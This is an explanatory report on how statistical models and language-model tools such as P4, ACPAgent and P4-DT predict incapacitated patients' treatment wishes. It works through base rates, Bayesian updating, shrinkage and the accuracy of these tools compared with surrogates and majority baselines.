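| Predictor | Right about the 65 who want CPR | Right about the 35 who refuse | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 65 | 0 | 65% | 50% |
| Mostly "yes" | 60 | 11 | 71% | 62% |
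| Even-handed | 46 | 25 | 71% | 71% |

Someone who would refuse CPR has good reason to prefer the even-handed predictor, which identifies 25 of the 35 refusers, while the other identifies only 11. Both predictors have the same overall accuracy, so readers can't tell from a reported accuracy of about 71% which kind of model the researchers have built.

Balanced accuracy is not always the better guide, though. In this example, it gives each person who refuses CPR nearly twice the weight of each person who wants it, because fewer people refuse. A hospital that only wanted to predict correctly for as many patients as possible would use ordinary accuracy, and if it had no other information, it should predict "yes" for everyone.

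### When should personal evidence override the norm?

There is usually some other information about the patient. Suppose he once told a friend that he would hate to be kept alive by machines. Suppose also that 40% of people who would refuse resuscitation have said something like this, compared with 10% of people who would want it. Someone who would refuse resuscitation is then four times as likely to have made the remark as someone who would want it.

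Of the 100 patients above, we would expect 14 of the 35 who refuse CPR and 6.5 of the 65 who want it to have made such a remark. So only about 32% of the patients who have made the remark (6.5 of 20.5) want CPR, and the best prediction for them is now refusal.

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 want resuscitation. Four of the ten who refuse it will have made the remark, but so will nine of the 90 who want it, because that group is so much larger. Nine of those 13 patients, or 69%, want resuscitation, so the best prediction for a patient who makes the same remark is still "yes".

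Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much likelier the evidence is from someone who wants treatment than from someone who refuses, which here is 1/4:

65% base rate: 65/35 × 1/4 ≈ 0.46, or a probability of 0.46/1.46 ≈ 32%

90% base rate: 90/10 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of 2.25/3.25 ≈ 69%

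Evidence about a patient changes the prediction only if it is strong enough to outweigh the base rate. If 65% of patients accept a treatment, the evidence must be more than about 1.9 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. If 90% accept, that ratio must be more than nine. For the Swiss question on which 92.2% of people gave the same answer, the threshold is nearly 12.

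This also affects what researchers see when they test a model. At the 65% base rate, using the remark raises accuracy from 65% to 72.5%, because per 100 patients it corrects the prediction for 14 who would refuse CPR and makes it wrong for 6.5 who would want it. At the 90% base rate, the remark triples the probability that this patient would refuse, from 10% to 31%, but it changes no predictions, so accuracy stays at 90% and doesn't reflect the new information. A tool that reports the probability, rather than only "yes", gives the doctor a reason to ask the family more questions.

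Several clues together can overturn a base rate that a single clue could not. Two independent remarks, each four times as likely to come from a refuser, are together 16 times as likely, which is enough to overturn even a 90% base rate. In practice, remarks are rarely independent. Someone who hates hospitals will probably say so to many people, and counting each report as new evidence would make a model far too confident. Researchers can estimate how much more likely a refuser is to make a given remark only by comparing what many people have said with what they want, so even a tool built around one patient's own words needs data about other people to interpret them.

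The outpatients in the 1991 study refused treatment in 85% of their responses about a persistent vegetative state. If we take that as the base rate for S, which is a stretch because she is 26, then wanting to continue the feeding becomes the better guess only if the evidence is about six times as likely to come from someone who would want it as from someone who would not. If her parents can say only that she loved life, that is hardly evidence, since people who would refuse the feeding love life too, and the majority's answer remains the best guess. But if she had seen a similar case on the news and told them clearly that she would want to be kept alive, that would be much stronger evidence, because few people who would refuse the feeding ever say that. Predicting refusal from the 85% figure would then mean ignoring the best evidence anyone has about her.

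## How do AI systems find out what one person wants?

Only good evidence about S herself could justify setting the 85% figure aside. Ways to collect such evidence include asking people to choose between treatments, letting them talk, and searching what they have already written. All of these methods depend on other people's preferences or judgments, though it isn't always obvious where.

### Repeated choices

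The most structured method is a discrete choice experiment (DCE), a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ on a fixed list of features. Reed and Ozdemir, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used a cancer survey in which each question compared two treatments with different expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and out-of-pocket cost.

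A statistical model estimates how much weight people give each feature of an option, using only the choices they make. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a 2026 survey in Sichuan, sets out the usual assumptions. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and people choose the option with the higher utility. Utility is the weighted sum of the option's features plus a random part for everything the survey doesn't measure.

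If V is the utility without the random part, the common logit model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two utilities. It is 50% when the utilities are equal and 73% when A's is higher by 1.

Suppose Susan has to choose between 24 months of life at limitation level 2 and 18 months at level 1, where a higher level means more limitation. Each month is worth 0.10 to her, and each level costs her 0.8:

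24 months, level 2: (24 × 0.10) − (2 × 0.8) = 0.8

18 months, level 1: (18 × 0.10) − (1 × 0.8) = 1.0

The difference of 0.2 gives Susan a 55% chance of choosing the shorter life. An average patient who values each month as Susan does, but loses only 0.4 per level of limitation, has a score of 1.6 for the longer option and 1.4 for the shorter, and so has a 55% chance of choosing the longer one. Choosing the shorter option means giving up six months to avoid one level of limitation. Susan would give up as many as eight months for that, and the average patient as many as four.

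One answer is weak evidence of which kind of patient Susan is. She is only about 1.2 times as likely as the average patient to pick the shorter option, so by Bayes' rule her choice hardly changes the odds.

Researchers have mostly used these surveys to describe groups, but the answers can also show how much individuals differ. *What matters most to patients with multiple myeloma?*, a 2022 study with 475 completed surveys, found that for every feature, at least one patient gave it 30 times as much weight as the patient who cared least. Because the lowest weights were close to zero, even a small weight could produce a ratio that large. *Beyond the Average*, a study of surgery for ulcerative colitis, gives more useful evidence of individual differences. A standard logit model may be good enough for average preferences, but it hid the wide range of preferences in the data. A mixed logit model,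 which lets the weights vary from person to person, could estimate how likely each respondent was to choose each operation.

### The pull towards the group mean

A mixed logit model can estimate one person's weights from only a few answers because it borrows from everyone else's. It first estimates how the weights vary across the group, then where in that range this person probably falls. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains that, in the Bayesian version, the result is roughly a weighted average:

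individual estimate ≈ w × (estimate from own answers) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. The weight w on the person's own answers rises with the number of answers, n. In the simplest case, w equals n / (n + k), where k is the number of answers at which the person's own answers and the group mean count equally. The value of k is larger when the answers are noisy or when members of the group seem similar.

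Suppose k is 10 and Susan's own answers always imply a loss of 0.8 per level. The six months are worth 0.6 to her, so she should prefer the shorter option if she loses more than 0.6 per level.

| Susan's answers | Weight on her own answers | Estimated loss per level | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 24 months |
| 5 | 33% | 0.53 | 24 months |
| 10 | 50% | 0.60 | Toss-up |
| 30 | 75% | 0.70 | 18 months |
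| 100 | 91% | 0.76 | 18 months |

After five answers, the model still predicts the population norm, even though Susan's answers alone suggest the opposite preference. The model is working as intended, because five noisy answers like hers could easily come from an average patient. Moving estimates towards the population average, known as shrinkage, makes them more accurate for most people, but for patients with minority preferences it moves the prediction towards a choice they would not make.

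The researcher's assumptions also matter. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains that assuming in advance that people differ little produces stronger shrinkage. So before Susan answers anything, the researcher has partly decided how unusual she can appear. More answers would reduce the assumption's influence. The same paper simulates people who make 15, 30 or 100 choices, but a seriously ill patient probably couldn't complete 100.

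Some researchers now skip the statistical model and put a person's earlier choices into an LLM's prompt. Reed and Ozdemir used real patients' choices to create 50 synthetic patients with 48 answers each, then had GPT-4 predict some of each patient's answers from the others. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) describes a similar test about kidney transplants. Prompting an LLM is convenient, but it provides no w that anyone can look up. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* notes that the amount of shrinkage in the Bayesian model is transparent.

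An LLM may also make poor use of a person's answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether LLMs could predict people's views about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Giving the LLMs 20 of a person's decisions improved their predictions of the rest little or not at all in any systematic way. Simple models fitted to the same 20 decisions did much better, so the decisions contained information that the LLMs failed to use. These were moral judgments about other people, though, and an LLM might do better with choices about someone's own treatment. Cheng (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4's predictions improved with more sample answers, up to about ten.

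### Choosing the next question

If Susan will answer only ten questions, they should be ones that help distinguish her preferences from the average patient's. The choice between 24 and 18 months does this poorly, because she and the average patient would each pick either option about half the time. A better question would offer 24 months at level 4 or 6 months at level 1. With the same weights, Susan would choose the shorter life 65% of the time and the average patient 35% of the time. One answer to this question provides nearly as much evidence as nine answers to the first, measured by the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

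In active learning, the system works out for itself which question to ask next. One form, preferential Bayesian optimisation, tries to find a person's favourite option in as few comparisons as possible. *DT-PBO* (2025) explains the steps:

1. The system starts with a prior, a provisional estimate of how much the person values each possible option and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. The person compares two options, which is easier than explaining why a slice of cake deserves a 7 and not an 8.
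3. The system updates its estimates using Bayes' rule.
4. A formula called an acquisition function scores the possible next comparisons, and the system asks the one with the highest score.

The last three steps repeat until the system meets some rule for stopping.

The usual prior treats all options as equally good, so when answers are few, it pulls the estimates towards indifference rather than towards the popular choice. Because the calculation never uses the population average, the system has to learn from Susan even what nearly everyone wants, such as less pain. With only ten questions, leaving out the average could do more harm than good.

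Most such systems use a flexible statistical model that is hard for patients or doctors to interpret. *DT-PBO* replaces it with a small decision tree, which could show a person, for example, that the system has inferred they dislike anything above limitation level 2. On eight standard test functions it was competitive with the usual models. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) instead work on the acquisition function, the rule for choosing the next comparison to present. Their rule looks one step ahead and favours the comparison whose answer should most improve the system's eventual choice. They derived an exact formula for a calculation that researchers had considered intractable. The rule often beat existing ones on benchmarks, though they also describe a case where it does badly. These benchmark results don't measure how well either method works with patients.

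*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a medical decision. Its system asks only questions whose answers could change the choice of treatment. For Susan's choice between 24 and 18 months, the system would need to find out whether she loses more or less than 0.6 per level, but not whether she loses 0.8 or 1.5.

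Giordani and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data from people with Parkinson's disease, comparing two kinds of drug treatment across 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. With the same number of questions, it estimated treatment effects more accurately than existing methods and led to better treatment choices. But the questions are meant for clinicians, and the preference model describes an average clinician. The only patient information in that model is sex, age group and time since the disease began. The researchers note that patients value outcomes differently, yet their model would assign identical trade-offs to two women of the same age who had been ill for equally long. The same mathematics could be used to learn from one patient's answers, but they didn't test that.

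Tools for actual patients mostly use older techniques. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) found 50 studies, up to April 2023, of tools that measure patients' preferences to help them decide. The most common technique, used in 16 studies, was adaptive conjoint analysis. Patients rank or rate features of their options, and the software uses their answers to design choices that focus on what matters most to them. The review found no proof that any one technique is best. Three controlled studies of adaptive conjoint analysis measured how conflicted patients were about their decision, and found them no less conflicted than patients who got educational material, usual care or a simpler exercise.

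Patients also have to be willing to answer. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (2025) had 123 people in Germany try five methods on an imaginary progressive disease:

- dividing 100 points among effectiveness, side effects and how the drug is taken;
- picking the most and least important of these;
- saying how many years of life they would give up for full health;
- saying what risk of immediate death they would accept for full health;
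- PAPRIKA, which compares pairs of treatments that differ in exactly two features.

Participants rated PAPRIKA best on five of six statements, including how well it let them express their preferences. These ratings measure whether people like a method, not whether it gets their preferences right. Nearly 90% of participants had a high school or university diploma, and more than half of those who started the questionnaire never finished it. People in poor health, who are the most likely to need these methods, tended to find them more complex.

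All these methods are limited by their list of features, and better questions about those features can't fix that. Patients could add a feature of their own in only three of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed. If Susan mainly wants to stay well enough to look after her husband, and that isn't on the list, the software won't detect it.

### Open conversation

An LLM can ask Susan what worries her and follow up on her answers. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites two such tools, PreCare and one by Foo and colleagues, as showing that LLMs can help people explore their values and notice conflicts among those values. The system turns the conversation into a description of what the person cares about. Park and colleagues skipped this description and gave a model the interview itself.

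The description is a likely weak point. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) report in *PREDICT* that LLMs often infer broad, generic preferences from what people do. A medical equivalent might be "values quality of life and time with family". That is true of nearly everyone, including people who would make opposite choices, so it doesn't help predict what Susan would choose.

One method tests an LLM's description of a person's preferences against the person's behaviour. The LLM uses the description to do a task as the person would, compares the result with what the person did, and revises the description, up to three times per example. It also splits compound preferences into parts, scores each part against several examples from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), and discards parts with a low average score. In tests with simulated users, the method improved on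 earlier ones by 66% in a simple game and 41% in a writing task.

Suppose a model infers from a medical conversation that Susan wants to avoid hospital. It could predict that she would refuse an overnight stay for a heart test and check by asking her, which a model that only summarised her words would have no reason to do. If she says she would go, the inference is wrong, and she may dread the anaesthetic instead.

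The influence of other people's preferences is harder to see in a conversation with an LLM than in a mixed logit model. When Susan says she "doesn't want to be a burden", she could mean money, her daughter's time or her own pride. Unless the LLM asks her, it guesses based on what it learned from other people's writing.

### Existing records

S cannot answer questions, so any system that predicts her wishes has to work from what already exists. In their 2024 proposal for the P4, Earp and colleagues list several possible sources:

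- emails, blog and social media posts, and health records that show past treatment decisions;
- questionnaires or interviews about imagined treatments, completed while the person was competent;
- DCEs, perhaps as a game on a phone;
- answers from relatives and others close to the patient, probably collected after the patient loses capacity.

Developers would build the P4 by fine-tuning an existing LLM on this material, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. They could give medical material more influence than, say, shopping history by repeating it more often during training. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide for them, and how certain they would be about both. In February 2026, Earp and colleagues accepted that only experiments could settle many of their critics' doubts. They had not yet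 completed a detailed prototype.

Early experiments show that fine-tuning can capture a person's way of arguing. Earp and colleagues cite one model trained on the publications of three of their co-authors, and another trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, which gave answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his. But philosophers publish their opinions as part of their job, while S, who is 26, may have written thousands of messages without mentioning a feeding tube.

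Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that fine-tuning is the wrong tool whatever the records contain. If S did write about life support, her family should read what she wrote, because fine-tuning would lose whom she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking. If she never wrote about anything relevant, the model would still answer in something like her style, but fill the gap with patterns from its original training data. Its answer would seem to reflect S's own views but would be a prediction from the population, like a PPP's.

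Earp and colleagues treat this fallback as a technical problem. How strongly a model reflects its original training depends on choices such as how many of its layers the developers update and how often they repeat the personal data. These choices do matter, but they can only strengthen evidence already in the personal data, so repeating S's holiday messages won't reveal what she thought about artificial feeding.

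The P4 would still need other people's data to interpret a patient's words, so their 2024 paper goes too far in also claiming that, with enough personal data, the patient would not need to resemble other people. One version of the P4 would deliberately start from a model trained on population surveys or health records. In the version that uses relatives' answers, the surrogates' own values would again influence the predictions.

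Marchegiani would use AI to search the records instead. A "Patient Preference Retriever" would find relevant statements, sort them into those for and against a treatment, and show them word for word with their date, source and context. As an example of a good reason a P4 could give, Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a 1990 email in which John, saddened by a friend's father's stroke, says he would never want to be kept alive like that. This example suits Marchegiani's design better than theirs, because a fine-tuned model could invent such an email, while a retriever could show the real one.

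Still, many people's records will contain no clear statement, just weak clues that matter only in combination. A retriever would leave S's husband and parents, who already disagree, to combine these clues. A predictive model might combine them better, but only if its developers had tested it on many people whose wishes they knew.

Some of the records may also mislead. Critics of the P4 point out that people choose what to show on social media, and Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to look good when they discuss future care with a doctor. Health records show what patients agreed to, often on a doctor's advice, so Susan's would show that she accepted surgery but not that she regretted it.

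### Dilemmas with reasons

People could teach a system their preferences before they lose the ability to state them. Sim and colleagues tried this in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 and over, using ACPAgent, a prototype built on GPT-4o. Participants first chose the daily activities and care goals that mattered to them. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost.

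They then worked through five scenarios about CPR, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each, they said whether they would want CPR and why before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons. They could then agree or disagree, explain what the system had missed and change their ratings. Their latest answers went into the prompt for the next scenario. The system was not fine-tuned and used only the most recent round, so it did not build up a full history of the person.

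A patient's reasons can reveal differences that a yes-or-no answer misses. Two people might both refuse CPR in the scenario about moving to a nursing home, one to spare her family the cost and the other because she could not bear to depend on strangers. If insurance covered the home, only the first might change her mind. But stated reasons aren't always reliable, and the 2024 P4 paper notes that many patients struggle to explain their preferences.

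P4-DT, a later prototype, uses varied scenarios and free-text explanations to form a decision policy, a general account of how the person decides that it can apply to new cases. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore's medical school, similarly describes the current P4 as a system that learns how someone's priorities change with the situation, shows which values led to each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. P4 is partly meant to help people work out what they want, so it may change the preferences it is meant to learn. Nine of the 15 people who used ACPAgent changed at least one stated preference while using it.

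NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, the figure Sim and colleagues give for ACPAgent. Participants agreed with the recommendation after reading it in 65 of 75 cases, but in nine of those they had chosen the opposite beforehand. ACPAgent therefore matched their original choice in 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although that rule has an advantage because it is based on these same 15 people's answers.

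## How accurately do language models predict a patient's choices?

ACPAgent, a prototype that 15 people in Singapore trained to represent them, matched 56 of their 75 choices, only three more than giving everyone the most common answer would. It correctly predicted 12 of the 22 choices that went against the majority, all of which the common answer misses, but got nine of the 53 majority choices wrong.

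This table breaks down the results that Sim and colleagues published for each scenario.

| Scenario | Wanted CPR (of 15) | ACPAgent right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable episode | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, still fairly well | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Nursing home, with worries about cost | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, relatives disagree | 3 | 12 | 12 |

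In the two scenarios that divided people most, ACPAgent was more accurate than assuming everyone would give the most common answer. It was less accurate than that assumption in a scenario where 12 of the 15 people agreed, and there it recommended CPR for five people who had refused it.

Much of ACPAgent's success with minority choices came from four participants who gave the same answer in every scenario. Three always refused CPR and one always accepted it. ACPAgent matched 18 of their 20 choices, compared with 11 for the most common answer. The other 11 participants changed their answers with the circumstances, so a system that accounted for their reasons should have improved predictions most for them. ACPAgent matched 38 of their 55 choices, compared with 42 for the most common answer.

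From the second scenario on, ACPAgent was right 44 times out of 60. An even cruder rule, repeating each participant's previous answer, would have been right 43 times. The results give little sign that the model used participants' reasons, though the sample is too small to rule it out. One of the researchers told Asia Research News, in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, that the agent's apparent personalisation may have inflated people's trust in it, which is another reason to judge it by the choices people made before they saw its advice.

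### Simulated cancer patients

Cheng and four co-authors tested GPT-4 on many more choices per person, but with 50 synthetic cancer patients instead of real people. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's 48 choices between treatments and predicted the other 20, for a total of 1,000 predictions per experiment. It got 70.5% right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%) when every patient had the same sample questions, and 69.9% (66.9% to 72.9%) when the researchers picked them at random.

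A third experiment varied the number of sample questions. GPT-4's accuracy was 53% with five and 64% with ten, and then levelled off. Since 53% is barely better than a coin toss, the first five answers had taught it very little about what the patient wanted, or even about what most patients wanted. It clearly learned something from the next five, but it may have learned about patients in general rather than about this one.

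That would happen if the 50 synthetic patients all gave the same weight to survival, health limitations and cost, and differed only through random variation in their answers. Each patient's choices would then be evidence about all the others. The team's later study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes earlier work with about 70% accuracy as relying on "homogeneous preference data", apparently referring to this experiment. If so, the sample contained no patients with minority preferences, and we can't tell from the 70% figure whether GPT-4 would recognise one.

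The spread of scores fits this explanation. Reed and Ozdemir, in the team's 2025 conference abstract, give a standard deviation across patients of 7.8 percentage points with identical questions and 10.9 with random ones. Suppose that every patient is equally predictable, and that GPT-4 has a 70% chance of being right on each of 20 questions. Luck alone would then produce a standard deviation of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.102, or about 10 points

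The scores therefore provide no evidence that GPT-4 understood some patients better than others. As expected, the scores varied less when everyone got identical questions, because everyone then faced the same mix of easy and hard ones. In a fourth experiment, GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more noticeably.

The team's 2025 abstract describes GPT-4 as surpassing caregivers, whose typical accuracy it puts at 50%, but the 2026 article describes the same results as comparable to surrogates'. The article's comparison fits better with the usual figure of 68% for surrogate accuracy. Neither comparison is very informative, though, because the 68% comes mostly from questions about life-saving treatment, while GPT-4 was predicting trade-offs between cancer treatments.

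A majority baseline would be a better comparison, but the article's abstract does not give one. For the experiment with identical questions, it would be easy to calculate as the average share of the 50 patients who chose the more popular treatment in each of the 20 test questions. GPT-4 would have done rather well if that share were 55%, but would have added nothing to a simple tally if it were 70%.

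### Simulated kidney patients

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients with different preferences. The researchers started from a real survey about accepting a kidney transplant, where the options differed in waiting time and in how long the kidney would work normally and then poorly. They simulated 605 patients, each of whom had their own weights for these features and made six choices between two kidneys. The researchers gave GPT-4 one, three or five of a patient's choices and asked it to predict another.

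GPT-4 predicted correctly for 75.5% of patients when given one earlier choice, 78.2% when given three and 80.0% when given five. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 percentage points. Its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 75.6 with one earlier choice and about 79 with three or five. These averages are close to its accuracy, but they don't show whether its confidence was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

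GPT-4 predicted patients' choices with 75.5% accuracy in the kidney study after seeing one earlier choice, but with only 53% accuracy in the cancer study after seeing five. It is unlikely to have learned more about a person from one answer than from five. The kidney questions were probably easier, perhaps because most patients usually preferred the same kidney of the two. If so, much of the 75.5% may reflect what almost anyone would choose. The abstract doesn't give a majority baseline to check this against, or a test in which GPT-4 saw none of the patient's earlier choices.

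The best evidence of learning about individuals is the accuracy gain of 4.5 percentage points between one choice and five, or about 27 more patients out of 605. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of learning and can make it look small. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients choosing between an early transplant and a longer wait for a better kidney, 90 have an 80% chance of choosing the early transplant and the other 10 have a 40% chance.

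Predicting "early" for everyone: (90 × 0.8) + (10 × 0.4) = 76 right

Knowing every patient's preferences: (90 × 0.8) + (10 × 0.6) = 78 right

Perfect knowledge of all 100 patients adds only two points to the overall score, but it raises accuracy for the ten unusual patients from 40% to 60%. The 4.5-point gain could therefore come from a large improvement for a small minority or a slight improvement for everybody. Distinguishing between the two would require separate results for patients with minority preferences, which the abstract does not report.

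GPT-4's summary of the types of patient in the data matched the subgroups that the original survey's researchers had found. However, a model that describes these types correctly can still assign a particular patient to the wrong one.

The team also had to rewrite its prompts because GPT-4 at first sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question. They warn that GPT-4's performance can depend on how the prompt is worded and how the data is laid out. If they tested new prompts on the same patients they used for the final scores, those scores are probably slightly too high.

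### Are simulated patients easier to predict?

A patient simulated from a choice model is a formula with some random noise. The formula uses every feature on the list and nothing else, and its weights never change. Real patients get tired, misread questions and ignore features they find confusing. Some follow a rule of thumb, such as never choosing a treatment that would leave them dependent on others. They may also care about something the survey leaves out.

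GPT-4 may be especially good at predicting choices that follow a formula. Reed and Ozdemir found that its predictions agreed with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person weighs how good each outcome is by how likely it is. This held whether the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an assistant or as the patient, and whether GPT-4 gave reasons or only an answer. If the simulated patients make the same kind of calculation, GPT-4 only has to find the right weights. With a real patient, it would also have to work out how the person thinks.

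Simulated patients are harder to predict than real ones in one respect, because their choices are partly random. Even with Susan's exact weights, a predictor would be right only 55% of the time about her choice between 24 and 18 months of life. A real patient who departs from the formula may have a reason that an interviewer could discover.

Researchers who simulate patients know the true weights, unlike those who study real patients, so they can calculate the highest accuracy anyone could reach. For each question, this ceiling is the logit model's probability for the option with the higher utility, such as 88% when the utilities differ by 2. Averaging over all the test questions gives the ceiling for the whole study. GPT-4's 80.0% for the kidney patients would be close to the best possible if the ceiling was 82%, but well short of it if the ceiling was 95%. Without the ceiling and the majority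 baseline, we can't tell where GPT-4's score falls between the accuracy possible with no information about the individual and the accuracy possible with the patient's true weights.

The choice of model matters too. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is now several generations old. Newer models would probably learn more from the same answers, and one with access to statistical software could fit a choice model itself. *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that there was much room to improve, at least in predicting moral judgments about who should receive a kidney. A neural network, one of the simple models that beat the LLMs in that paper, predicted 82.4% of a person's other decisions from 20 examples, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. GPT-4's scores are therefore a poor guide to the limit of what AI can do. Even a newer model, though, could not predict the random part of the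 patients' choices, which limits how accurate any model can be.

### Ratings instead of choices

Early work on LLMs and incapacitated patients did not measure how accurately the models predicted patients' choices. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios about imaginary patients who could not decide for themselves and needed a treatment decision soon. They gave each patient five value profiles, using ranking questionnaires, written questionnaires and short free-text descriptions. LLMs then identified the treatment in question and recommended whether to give it, and three experts rated the results.

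The experts rated the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically plausible and reasonable, but 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. A recommendation can be sensible for most people with a severe stroke but wrong for a particular patient. The modest difference in scores is what one would expect if the model were better at medical reasoning than at accounting for individual patients' values.

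The study had no patient choices against which to check the experts' ratings, so it has neither an accuracy figure nor a majority baseline. The average rating of 3.58 also doesn't show how often the recommendations contradicted the patient's values outright, because it could come from recommendations that were all fairly good or from a mix of excellent and terrible ones. In six of the 50 scenarios, the models failed to correctly identify the treatment being decided on.

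Because each patient had five value profiles, the design would let Nolan and colleagues run a more revealing test by comparing the recommendations for one medical situation under very different values. If the model gives the same advice for a profile that puts comfort above everything and one that puts survival above everything, it is not using the profile, however plausible the advice sounds.

Recommendations scored highest when the values were given as short free text. This is encouraging for tools that let patients describe their values in their own words, but the researchers had simulated the text too. A paragraph written to express a set of values is likely to be much clearer than what a frightened patient would say.

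### Real patients and their surrogates

Prince and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research had not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences worse than surrogates do or equally well. The Swiss models, which were not language models, had already outperformed partners on a single question about CPR. In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues published a direct comparison for P4-DT, the prototype that infers a patient's decision policy from their answers to scenarios and their written explanations.

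In a test with 12 real pairs of patients and surrogates, P4-DT correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices. The surrogates correctly predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% with P4-DT's help. If every pair faced the same number of decisions, these percentages are consistent with five decisions per pair, or 60 in all. P4-DT would then have been right about 49 of them, and the surrogates about 33 on their own and 37 with help.

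This is the most direct evidence so far that a language-model tool can predict patients' choices more accurately than the people who would otherwise decide for them. The gap of nearly 27 points is large, but the study included only 12 patients. Treating the 60 decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 89% for P4-DT's accuracy, and the true uncertainty is greater because one patient's five answers tend to be correlated. If the model got every choice wrong for one additional patient, its score could fall by several points.

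The 12 surrogates also scored unusually low, at 55.0%, which is 13 points below the usual benchmark. The scenarios may have been harder than most, or these relatives may have been worse than most at guessing. P4-DT had an advantage because it learned from the patient's answers to other scenarios, while relatives normally rely on years of conversation about other things. A relative who had just read the same answers might have done much better.

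P4-DT's gain from knowing the patient depends on how often the most common answer would have been right. In ACPAgent's five scenarios, it was right 71% of the time. At that rate, it would have matched 42 or 43 of the 60 choices in P4-DT's test, and knowing the patient would have added six or seven correct predictions. If the patients were evenly split, the gain would be about 19. Either result would be better than ACPAgent's, but only the larger gain would mean that the model usually recognises patients who disagree with the majority.

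Thiha and colleagues provide another kind of evidence that P4-DT used what patients told it. Giving it their scenario decisions and free-text explanations raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points over value ratings, or nine more correct predictions out of 60. Two patients could both rate independence 9 out of 10, even if one would refuse a ventilator and the other would accept one for a month to get home again. A decision about a ventilator, with a reason attached, distinguishes them. Because P4-DT received the decisions and explanations together, it is unclear which helped more.

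### Why better advice barely helped

P4-DT was 26.7 points more accurate than the unaided surrogates, but using it improved their accuracy by only 6.7 points. In the 60-decision version, following its advice every time would have added 16 correct answers, while the surrogates added four. With only 12 pairs, that gain could easily be due to chance.

The surrogates may not have trusted P4-DT. Someone who has been married for 40 years has reason to overrule software that has seen a few of their spouse's answers, and surrogates had no way to check whether they or the software was right. Their own values may also have influenced their answers, as in the vignette experiments. A daughter who can't bear to let her father die may accept that P4-DT has correctly predicted his refusal and still choose treatment.

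Surrogates' predictions are hard to improve by other means, too. P4-DT's small effect is consistent with what Meier and colleagues report about advance care planning, even though P4-DT gave surrogates something more specific than a conversation they might only partly remember.

For patients, the 61.7% may matter more than the 81.7%. If a relative makes the final decision, a more accurate model helps the patient only to the extent that it changes the relative's choice. The surrogates may also have been right to resist in some cases, if they had good grounds for thinking that the patient would feel differently in a real situation than in an imagined one.

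Six of ACPAgent's 15 participants could not name a person they would trust to decide for them, and one of the researchers told Asia Research News that a growing number of people face a choice of "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". For these patients, it doesn't matter whether a model predicts their choices better than relatives would. A doctor who knows nothing about them will probably fall back on what most people would want, so a model has to beat the majority baseline.

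### What a larger test would need

Evidence from real patients is still scarce, partly because hospitals are not using preference predictors. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that nobody has successfully put one into clinical practice. It attributes this to their design: they are meant to capture a few broad preferences for every situation, and they ignore the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. It proposes building them for particular decisions instead, such as those about severe brain injury in intensive care.

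Ahmad's project in Seattle would use real hospital data, including injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographics. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, the project eventually aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly how often surrogates already do.

Measuring how accurately a model predicts the choices of minority-preference patients would require a study several times larger than any of those with real people, such as P4-DT's test, which had 12 patients. Estimating that accuracy to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 minority choices. If these are as common as in ACPAgent's scenarios, where they made up 29% of the total, the study would need about 330 decisions. At five decisions per patient, that means at least 66 patients, and probably more because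 each patient's answers are related.

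## Do models use personal data, or repeat the average?

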